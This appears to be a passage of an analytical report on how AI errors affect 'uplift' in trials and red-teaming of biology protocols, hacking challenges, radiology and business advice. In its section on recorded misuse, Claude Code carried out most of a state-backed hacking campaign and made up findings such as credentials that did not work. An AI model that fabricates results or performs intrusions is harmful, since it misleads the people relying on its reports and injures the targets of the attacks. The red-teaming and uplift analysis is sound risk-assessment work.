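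Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

It makes sense to lower the estimate because novices found the work hard, but less sense to lower it because the AI gave wrong advice, since a forecast for 2028 shouldn't depend much on the mistakes of 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and handle poorly worded questions much better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. The forecasters gave their answers before that reanalysis came out.

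After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. The reanalysis suggests that this may be too low. If better advice on DNA assembly raised the number of successes at that task from 12 to about 25, and a third of those people completed all three core tasks, as 4 of the original 12 did, about 8 of 77 would finish, or 11%. The forecasters did not expect a rate that high until 2030. The calculation makes the same generous assumptions as the earlier one, but it leaves out any improvement in the AI's advice on the other two tasks.

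### What a better trial would need

Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models improve. Even the improvement just described would be hard to detect with the same number of people. Telling 11% from 6.6% takes about 650 people per group, by the formula used above. The researchers could recruit many more people, choose core tasks that more novices can finish, or use progress through the steps as their main measure.

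According to METR's account, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year and testing several models together, since most of the cost is fixed. It also asks how researchers can search hundreds of pages of conversation to find where a model gave wrong advice.

For studying negative uplift, the most useful addition would be a record of what people in both groups chose at each important decision and what the AI had advised. Researchers could then see how often the AI's advice led people to abandon a good choice, how often it led them to correct a bad one, and how many people with only a search engine got the same decision wrong.

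## Errors in written protocols and plans

Active Site's laboratory trial was long and costly, and its completion rates gave little information about the AI's mistakes. A cheaper way to study those mistakes is to ask people to write down how they would carry out a procedure and have experts grade the plans. The experts can count the errors but can't tell whether the writer could do the work.

### Points and critical failures

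A protocol is a set of written instructions for a procedure. Graders can score it against a rubric that lists what a good protocol should contain. They can also count critical failures, which are mistakes that would each make the procedure fail.

A 20-point rubric for baking bread could give 19 points to a recipe that has exact weights, clear advice on kneading and the right oven temperature, but tells the baker to stir the yeast into boiling water, which kills it and stops the bread from rising. The same rubric could give only 12 points to a recipe that is vague about kneading, shaping and storage but makes an ordinary loaf.

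When a protocol is scored by adding up points, good advice about the oven can make up for bad advice about the yeast, which it can't do in actual baking. A long protocol can therefore score 95% and still be certain to fail, much as the 20-step job described earlier usually failed even though the advice for each step was 95% reliable.

### Anthropic's protocol trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Scientists had already published the method. None of the participants had a background in biological weapons or defence. Some had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. The version of Mythos Preview in the trial had no safeguards, so refusals should not explain its mistakes.

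Graders used a rubric with 96 points and 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with Mythos Preview averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Protocols with none, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
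| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview by itself | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's threshold | – | 1.8 | 15% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes all 18 failures are equally likely and independent. The chance of avoiding every one is then (1 − m/18)^18, where m is the average number of failures. The protocols improved as the average fell from 6.6 to 4.3, but almost none would work in either case. Even at Anthropic's threshold, about 85% of protocols would contain at least one critical failure.

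In the trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. At most two of the 12 people who used Mythos Preview wrote a protocol with fewer than four critical failures.

The groups are too small to compare models precisely. The people with Opus 4.5 also took part in an earlier trial and could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three days. The extra day, or chance, may explain why they had fewer critical failures than people with the newer Opus 4.6.

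The comparison with people who had no AI is clearer. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, Anthropic's chart shows average scores of 27% for the internet-only group and 68% for the model alone, or about 26 and 65 points on a 96-point rubric.

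The model's errors reduced uplift without making it negative. The protocols people wrote with AI were flawed but better than those written without it, so uplift in quality was positive. Uplift in the number of protocols that would work was zero, because no group produced any. Unlike quality, that measure could not have shown negative uplift, because people without AI had no working protocols to begin with.

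The control group had only the internet because Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If the control group had used Opus 4.6, the uplift from Mythos Preview would have been smaller.

Reducing the number of critical failures in a protocol helps more if somebody can fix the rest. Suppose an expert fixes four fifths of the critical failures in each protocol. By the same rough calculation, about 41% of protocols that began with an average of 4.3 critical failures would end with none, compared with about 25% of those that began with an average of 6.6. A beginner who can't find any of the failures gains almost nothing from starting with fewer.

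Mythos Preview left three to five critical failures in each protocol it wrote by itself, about as many as biologists with PhD-level training left when they worked with it. The protocols it wrote alone also scored at or above the middle of the range for people who used the model. The biologists apparently either missed most of the model's errors or added about as many as they removed. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model had extra tools when it worked alone.

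The same model had done very well on automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long virology design tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that include images, it scored 57%, while experts average 22%. A model can answer separate questions better than experts and still fail to write a working protocol, because a protocol has to be right at every essential point.

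### Confident advice and unworkable ideas

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to red-team Mythos Preview by probing it for dangerous help. They rated its usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

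The experts complained most consistently that the model suggested complicated approaches instead of simpler, more practical ones. One expert reported that it had proposed incorrect technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". Its speculative predictions were also worded as confidently as well-established steps, and errors worded this confidently are hard to find in a long protocol.

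Several experts independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that it may only look that way, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Both could be true, since someone who knows little has a lot to gain from mostly correct advice but is a poor judge of how much of it is correct. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI even in their own field, so the ratings are better evidence of the kinds of errors the model makes than of the size of the uplift.

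In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and found technical gaps even in the best ones. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without flagging the problem.

GPT-4o similarly repeated people's own mistakes back to them in the survival experiment. The harm can be greater in a long planning task. A person may spend most of the 16 hours adding detail to an idea that a sceptical colleague would have rejected in the first hour. That would be negative uplift if the person would otherwise have dropped the idea and found a better one. The trial can't show whether this happened, because all ten participants had the model.

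Experts using the same model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have but can't replace expertise in the field.

### From invented sources to misreported ones

Language models have often cited papers that don't exist. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), that model almost never does this, but it occasionally misrepresents what a real paper found. Misrepresented findings are harder to catch than invented papers, because the reader has to open the paper and understand it rather than just search for its title.

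A more accurate model can leave some users with more undetected errors if its remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose an older model gets 10 citations in 100 wrong, all of them invented papers, and a careful beginner catches 8. A newer model gets 4 wrong, all of them misreported findings, and the beginner catches 1. The beginner now misses three errors instead of two. An expert who catches 3 of the newer model's 4 errors misses one.

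Those numbers are invented. Anthropic's account is based on what its testers noticed rather than on a count of errors. Older models probably misreported findings too, and testers may notice this more now that they rarely see invented papers.

The testers found other errors in Mythos 5.1's advice that a beginner would struggle to spot. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some precise-looking figures were guesses. The model also tended to reassure users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, but readily revised its plan when someone objected. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans.

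The evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 challenges bad ideas is mixed. Anthropic concluded overall that the model builds on whatever framing the user supplies. But some of the company's science fellows, who also took part in the red teaming, said it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Their plans still had large gaps, and experts rated them only marginally feasible. The fellows needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information, so whether the model objects may depend on how people ask.

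Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in the version it red-teamed, which lacked safeguards, than in the version it released, so the tests may overstate how often the released model errs.

A defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1 shows how much such a model can help despite its errors. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The model had not pointed out a trade-off between some of the proposed measures, but the experts noticed it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

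Newer models have kept many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no improvement on several weaknesses the company had found in Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. For example, the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how original a small change to existing work was.

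Mythos 5.2 saved participants much more time than Opus 5.5, but their plans were still hard to carry out. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

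A person who produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of three weeks has saved time but is no closer to carrying it out unless they or someone they work with can fix it. A team with experts can do more with such a draft. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with developing new kinds of weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

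### Novices who beat the internet but not the model

Most of Anthropic's participants were trained biologists, whereas Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on biology problems solved at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Its 57 participants attempted tasks from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models from early 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had the internet but no AI.

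Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

Scoring on three of the benchmarks was almost as strict as counting critical failures. Each question listed four to ten statements, and an answer was correct only if the person marked every true statement and no false ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Novices also did better with AI when the researchers gave partial credit.

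The novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that a novice with AI can replace an expert.

Most of the evidence about knowledge questions comes from only ten people, who had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Each answered many questions, some with AI and some without. The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one long programming or design task each.

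#### More confident and still often wrong

Novices with AI were more confident than novices without it throughout the tasks, but both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI earned about 45% of the possible credit on average, and those without it earned about 35%.

Even so, the novices probably lost more by failing to use good advice than by following bad advice. On a molecular-biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another biology benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify what it told them, but checking helps only if the person can tell which answer is right, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

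Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But some participants had found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, which could also have raised their scores, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

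#### The task on which AI did not help

The only benchmark without a gain was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the likely reason is that the researchers gave every participant, but not the models, the scientific paper explaining the method. People without AI could work directly from this reliable source, while the models had to find suitable sources themselves.

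The consultants in the BCG study and the patients who searched for their symptoms also did better without AI when they had good material or tools of their own. But the virology task is weak evidence for the same effect, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions participants needed and the models refused some requests. A refusal can lower a score without misleading anyone.

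### Errors in ordinary laboratory protocols

Many more people use AI for routine biology than for anything dangerous, and two benchmarks in the system card for Mythos 5.1 measure how well models handle this routine work. In one, a model must find and fix errors in a molecular-biology protocol. In the other, created by the software company Benchling, it must extend an existing protocol in new directions.

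| Model | Finding and fixing errors | Extending a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 63.9% |

Opus 5 was the best at extending protocols but scored 9 points below Mythos 5.1 at finding errors, so a model that writes a convincing next step isn't necessarily the best one to check it. Mythos 5.1 scored 70% at finding errors, but it may find a smaller share of the mistakes in a protocol it wrote itself, because whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to miss it.

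Automated grading adds some uncertainty. Anthropic warns that another of its biology tests can pass designs that would not work and exclude some approaches that might. A grader that checks a protocol for a particular answer can make both mistakes.

These benchmarks test models without people, so they don't measure uplift. By the earlier formula, an adviser that fixes 70% of the problems would help a laboratory worker who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones only if the worker would have fixed fewer than 70% alone.

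## Which users lose most

The users who lose most from an AI's confident errors could be any of three groups: those who accept wrong advice most often, those whose performance falls furthest, or those who end up furthest below what the AI could have given them. People who claim that novices lose most, because novices can't tell when the advice is wrong, commonly mix these up.

Suppose three people take the same test of 100 questions, with help from an AI that is right on 70. None of them can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but some accept more of its advice than others:

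| User | Advice accepted | Right alone | Right with AI | Change | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting beginner | 90% | 10 | 64 | +54 | −6 |
| Trusting professional | 80% | 80 | 72 | −8 | +2 |
| Sceptical amateur | 10% | 40 | 43 | +3 | −27 |

Among beginners, amateurs and professionals, only professionals do worse with AI. Beginners accept the most wrong advice, but they would have gotten few answers right on their own, so AI helps them greatly. Amateurs rarely follow wrong advice, but they miss most of the benefit.

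### Who accepts wrong advice most often

Experiments with radiologists suggest that less experienced people do accept more wrong advice. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared radiologists at three levels of experience. This was the experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
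|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. Suggestions that overstated the danger also biased the inexperienced group more, by an average of 4.0 on the study's measure, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced group.

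These figures don't show who lost most, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Suppose that, on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 45% of the time without a suggestion and the very experienced ones 80%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points in the inexperienced group and about 35 in the very experienced group. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice, because the AI was simulated.

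In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists, three at each of three experience levels, looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

The trainees were the easiest to mislead. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the site of a false alarm. With AI, they were certain in 7. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 false alarms with AI, up from 9 without it. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without AI.

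But the trainees also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the more experienced groups found nearly all of them either way. The share of aneurysm-free scans that the trainees correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance. The radiologists overwhelmingly agreed that catching real aneurysms matters far more than avoiding false alarms, so by their standard the AI helped the trainees overall, even though they were the group it misled most.

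With only three people at each level, one unusual reader could change the pattern. Kim and colleagues also chose the scans according to what the AI had flagged, so their study provides little evidence about what happens when an AI misses an aneurysm and a trainee is reassured by the lack of a flag.

### Business owners in Kenya

The best evidence that weaker users can end up worse off comes from a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, food stalls and internet cafés. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Half of the owners, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The other half got training guides, which almost none of them mentioned when they later described changes to their business. The researchers asked the owners about their revenue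 and profit four times over about the next two months.

On average, the adviser made no statistically significant difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses started below and above the median. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

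The two halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference probably came from which advice they acted on. The adviser offered three to five suggestions at a time, and owners in both halves typically received about 15 in total. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without AI reported using discounts or advertising, and AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It did not raise the share among stronger owners, who were more likely to find changes that suited their own business, such as another power source during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

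A discount can easily do harm. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, from 20 shillings to 10. The shop then has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit, which a shop on a busy street might manage but one with few passing customers may never do.

So the weaker owners may have been hurt by advice that didn't suit their businesses, rather than by confident false statements. Checking "offer a discount" against another source would not reveal a mistake, and the owner has to know whether a discount makes sense for the business. The researchers had warned everyone with the adviser that its advice could be incorrect or unhelpful and had encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow, but the weaker half still lost money.

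This explanation is less certain than the loss itself, because the researchers didn't control which advice people followed. Stronger owners without AI reported using discounts or advertising about as often (55%) as weaker owners with AI, so these tactics alone don't explain poor results. Weaker owners may have used them badly or had less money to survive a mistake. They also aren't necessarily less skilled, since a business can start out weak because of its location or a lack of savings.

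The adviser's effect did not differ significantly between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who didn't. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some knowledge of their own to use AI advice well, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can help supply it.

### When skilled people lose

The consultants who chose the wrong brand and the developers who took longer with AI were skilled. Those trials had no novices doing the same work, so they show that AI can make experts perform worse, but not that it hurts experts more than beginners.

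In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta, which develops the Llama models, asked 62 of its employees to attempt two simulated cyberattacks of similar difficulty. Half the employees were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on the first challenge with only ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on the second with Llama 3 405B.

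| Group | Phases completed with AI | Average time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds |

Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, so the 6% loss doesn't show that AI harmed the experts, and even the novices' gain could be due to chance. No novice finished every phase of either challenge.

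The order of the two sessions makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone worked without AI first, so people could use what they had learned in the session with AI, which would make the AI look better than it was. But some people had less time in the second session because they had meetings, and some waited for the model to finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Both would make the AI look worse. If the researchers had randomised the order, they could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of AI.

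The experts' comments suggest how AI could have slowed them down. One said the model was good at evaluating next steps but poor at identifying which specific attack to try. Another said it often reduced efficiency by trying to be more helpful than necessary. Long answers take time to read, and an expert who already has a good plan gains little from them.

A newer and larger trial also found bigger gains for novices. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI on three series of hacking challenges. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without AI.

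These estimates were generally not statistically significant either, but neither group did worse with AI on the easiest series. Novices gained most on the first questions in a series, which suggests AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical participants. This speed comparison is weak because it leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed which people succeeded.

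Results from a hacking contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, suggest instead that less skilled users lose most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. It also reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without it. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, some lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower and got stuck in unproductive loops.

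The teams in this contest were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the fast ones may already have been better. Running an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, may also require different skills from asking a chatbot for advice. A beginner can ask a chatbot a question and try the answer, but may not notice when an agent has spent an hour repeating a failed approach.

The task matters too, since the same novice could gain from AI on one part of a job and lose from it on another. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people analysing unfamiliar software, found that AI raised novices' comprehension to expert level. AI worked best for summarising code at the start and worst for finding security flaws, where false alarms harmed trust and performance.

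### Who gets least of what the AI can give

Novices often score below the AI they use, as they did on several biology benchmarks in a study by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers tested experts only without AI, so nobody knows whether experts with AI would have scored closer to the model or further from it.

An expert could well fall further short of the AI's accuracy than a beginner. An expert who is right 50% of the time alone and accepts only 10% of the advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right 54% of the time. A beginner who is right 10% of the time alone and accepts 80% of the same advice will be right 74% of the time. The expert's caution makes sense when the AI is poor, but it loses most of the benefit when the AI is good.

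A quiz tournament gives some evidence of how this happens. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence ratings, and then gave a final answer.

One of the weaker teams relied on AI too much, and one of the stronger teams relied on it too little. Teams of middling skill balanced the two mistakes best. In another part of the game, teams could silence an AI teammate, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so than they would have otherwise. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AI teammates too readily.

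Gor and colleagues report that when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. They also report that the stronger teams were particularly prone to this mistake.

The losses were small compared with the gains. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from extra time to discuss the question. The tournament had only nine teams, and even the weakest players were experienced, so it can't establish a general link between skill and reliance.

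People can also do worse than an AI because they have to carry out its advice themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) took the challenges that nearly everyone in the hacking trial had failed and gave them to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

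The models were newer than those in the trial, so the difference doesn't measure how much the participants had wasted. But it shows that findings about skill can become outdated quickly. A novice who chooses among a chatbot's suggestions and types the commands can go wrong at every step. An agent can run a command, see that it failed and try another, so the novice's ability to spot wrong advice matters less. This works best for tasks whose results a computer can check.

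### People with some training

In the earlier calculation with three hypothetical users, the intermediate user lost most from an AI that was right only 20% of the time, but only the expert lost from one that was right half the time. The prediction that intermediate users lose most therefore applies to a bad AI, or to the questions a good AI gets wrong.

No trial has tested this prediction properly. In the mammogram experiment, moderately experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions almost as often as inexperienced ones. They may have lost more, since they would probably have read more of those mammograms correctly on their own, but nobody measured this. In the aneurysm study, the middle group did about as well with AI as without it. The middling quiz teams handled AI advice best, which might seem to contradict the prediction, but the quiz AIs were too accurate to test it.

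Other trials did not study people of intermediate skill as a separate group. The Kenyan trial divided owners into two halves, and Meta compared security experts with everyone else. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant difference by experience in biology, but all its participants were new to laboratory work. The technical participants in the newer hacking trial come closest to an intermediate group. They seemed to gain less than novices on the easiest challenges, but the trial had no experts to compare them with.

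A proper test would give people at several skill levels the same task, with and without AI, and record how often the AI's advice was right. It should also include people who know the theory but lack practice, and people with practice in a related field. The first group may spot a false claim but miss an impractical instruction, while the second may do the reverse.

### Whom to study when assessing misuse

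Researchers who assess misuse disagree about whether to test complete novices. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange, then a policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued that risk assessment in biology has focused too much on novices. He said that undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit, but that AI probably most helps people with intermediate expertise, such as those with a PhD in one relevant subject.

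Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. A common formula for such a curve is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a person's skill relative to the difficulty of the task. Suppose AI adds 1 to everyone's x:

| User | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (x = −4) | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| Partly trained (x = −0.5) | 38% | 62% | +24 points |
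| Expert (x = 3) | 95% | 98% | +3 points |

Bad advice that lowered everyone's x by 1 would also do the most damage in the middle. A partly trained person at x = 0.5 would fall from 62% to 38%, while a novice could lose only a percentage point or two. If both groups respond to bad advice in the same way, it can do the most harm to the people whom good advice helps most.

People with some training may respond differently from novices, because they can recognise errors that a novice would follow. Anthropic's testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge a model's recommendations caught more of its mistakes. If trained users do respond differently, a trial with novices will overstate how much the same errors would hold them back. But even biologists with PhD-level training left several critical failures in the protocols they wrote with AI, so people with partial expertise are far from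 reliable at catching errors.

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If there are 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and both are equally likely to want to cause harm, the biologists pose the greater total risk only if each is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That could be true for a very difficult attack, where a novice's chance of success may be close to zero, but it is much less likely for an easy one. The two groups may also not be equally likely to want to cause harm. Moulange gave the example of Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher who allegedly sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

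The most useful group to test depends on the task. Wiblin and Moulange agreed that novices might gain most on the simplest attacks, while perhaps only a state programme could use AI on the hardest. The hacking trial loosely fits this pattern, since novices seemed to gain most on the easiest challenges and almost everyone failed the harder ones.

Moulange said in January 2026 that researchers had looked for evidence that AI helps novices and had not really found it. The following month, Zhang and colleagues reported large gains for novices on biology tasks done at a computer, although Active Site's trial found no clear gain in the laboratory. Moulange's case for the middle group rests partly on Anthropic's trials, in which biologists with PhDs got more help from successive models. Those results show that trained people gain, but researchers would have to test them and novices on the same task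 to show that trained people gain more.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* likewise recommends interpreting tests of AI models in light of the intended users' expertise. A lack of uplift among undergraduates is weak evidence about whether AI would help a trained biologist with one unfamiliar step. Researchers could give each such expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results helps when no two experts have the same training.

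## AI errors in recorded cases of misuse

Unlike trials, which test volunteers who don't intend any harm, records of real misuse cover people who intended harm or at least broke a company's rules to get help with dangerous work. The most detailed records are about hacking, where AI errors slowed attackers but rarely seem to have stopped them. The biology records show what people asked and sometimes what the AI answered, but very little about what those people did next.

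### A hacking campaign with invented results

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while the operators chose targets and approved the most important steps.

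Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some intrusions succeeded despite these errors. Anthropic disrupted the campaign by banning the accounts as it identified them. In one sequence of steps, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If most of the checking happened in those reviews, the errors only slightly reduced the time Claude saved.

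The operators probably caught some errors more easily than others. A false password fails the first time someone tries it, but an exaggerated discovery can waste more time because someone has to recognise that the information was already public. If Claude missed a way into a network, the operators might never have known.

It isn't clear how many targets escaped because of Claude's mistakes, since good defences or Anthropic's bans could also have saved them. It's also unclear what the group would have achieved without AI. A state-sponsored group probably had skilled hackers already, so Claude may mainly have let it attack more targets at once. Claude's errors probably reduced uplift, but nothing suggests they made it negative.

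Some critics distrusted the whole account. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. But a company trying to exaggerate its model's power would have had little reason to disclose that the model made up results.

### Easy targets and hard ones

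AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes much less skilled attackers, a Russian-speaking individual or small group apparently motivated by money. Over about five and a half weeks in January and February 2026, they broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. From there, the attackers got deep into the networks of several organisations.

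The attackers largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on to easier targets when they met better defences. AI error may have contributed to these failures, but the evidence points mostly to the attackers' lack of skill and to good defences.

The attackers wrote in their notes that some targets had installed security updates, had closed the connections an attack needed, or ran software the attack wouldn't work on. AWS judged the AI's commands technically accurate, but found that the attackers couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or work out why an attack had failed.

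The tools the AI wrote worked in ordinary conditions but failed in unusual ones. The AI may also have recommended some of the attacks that couldn't work on a target's software, but AWS does not report who chose them or what the attackers had told the AI about the target.

AI error is hard to separate from lack of skill as a cause of failure because skill affects how much an error sets the user back. A good programmer might take ten minutes to repair a fragile tool that a beginner would have to abandon. Researchers could test both explanations by giving the same flawed tools to skilled hackers and corrected tools to beginners. If the skilled hackers succeeded, the flaws alone would not explain the failures, and if the beginners succeeded, neither would lack of skill alone.

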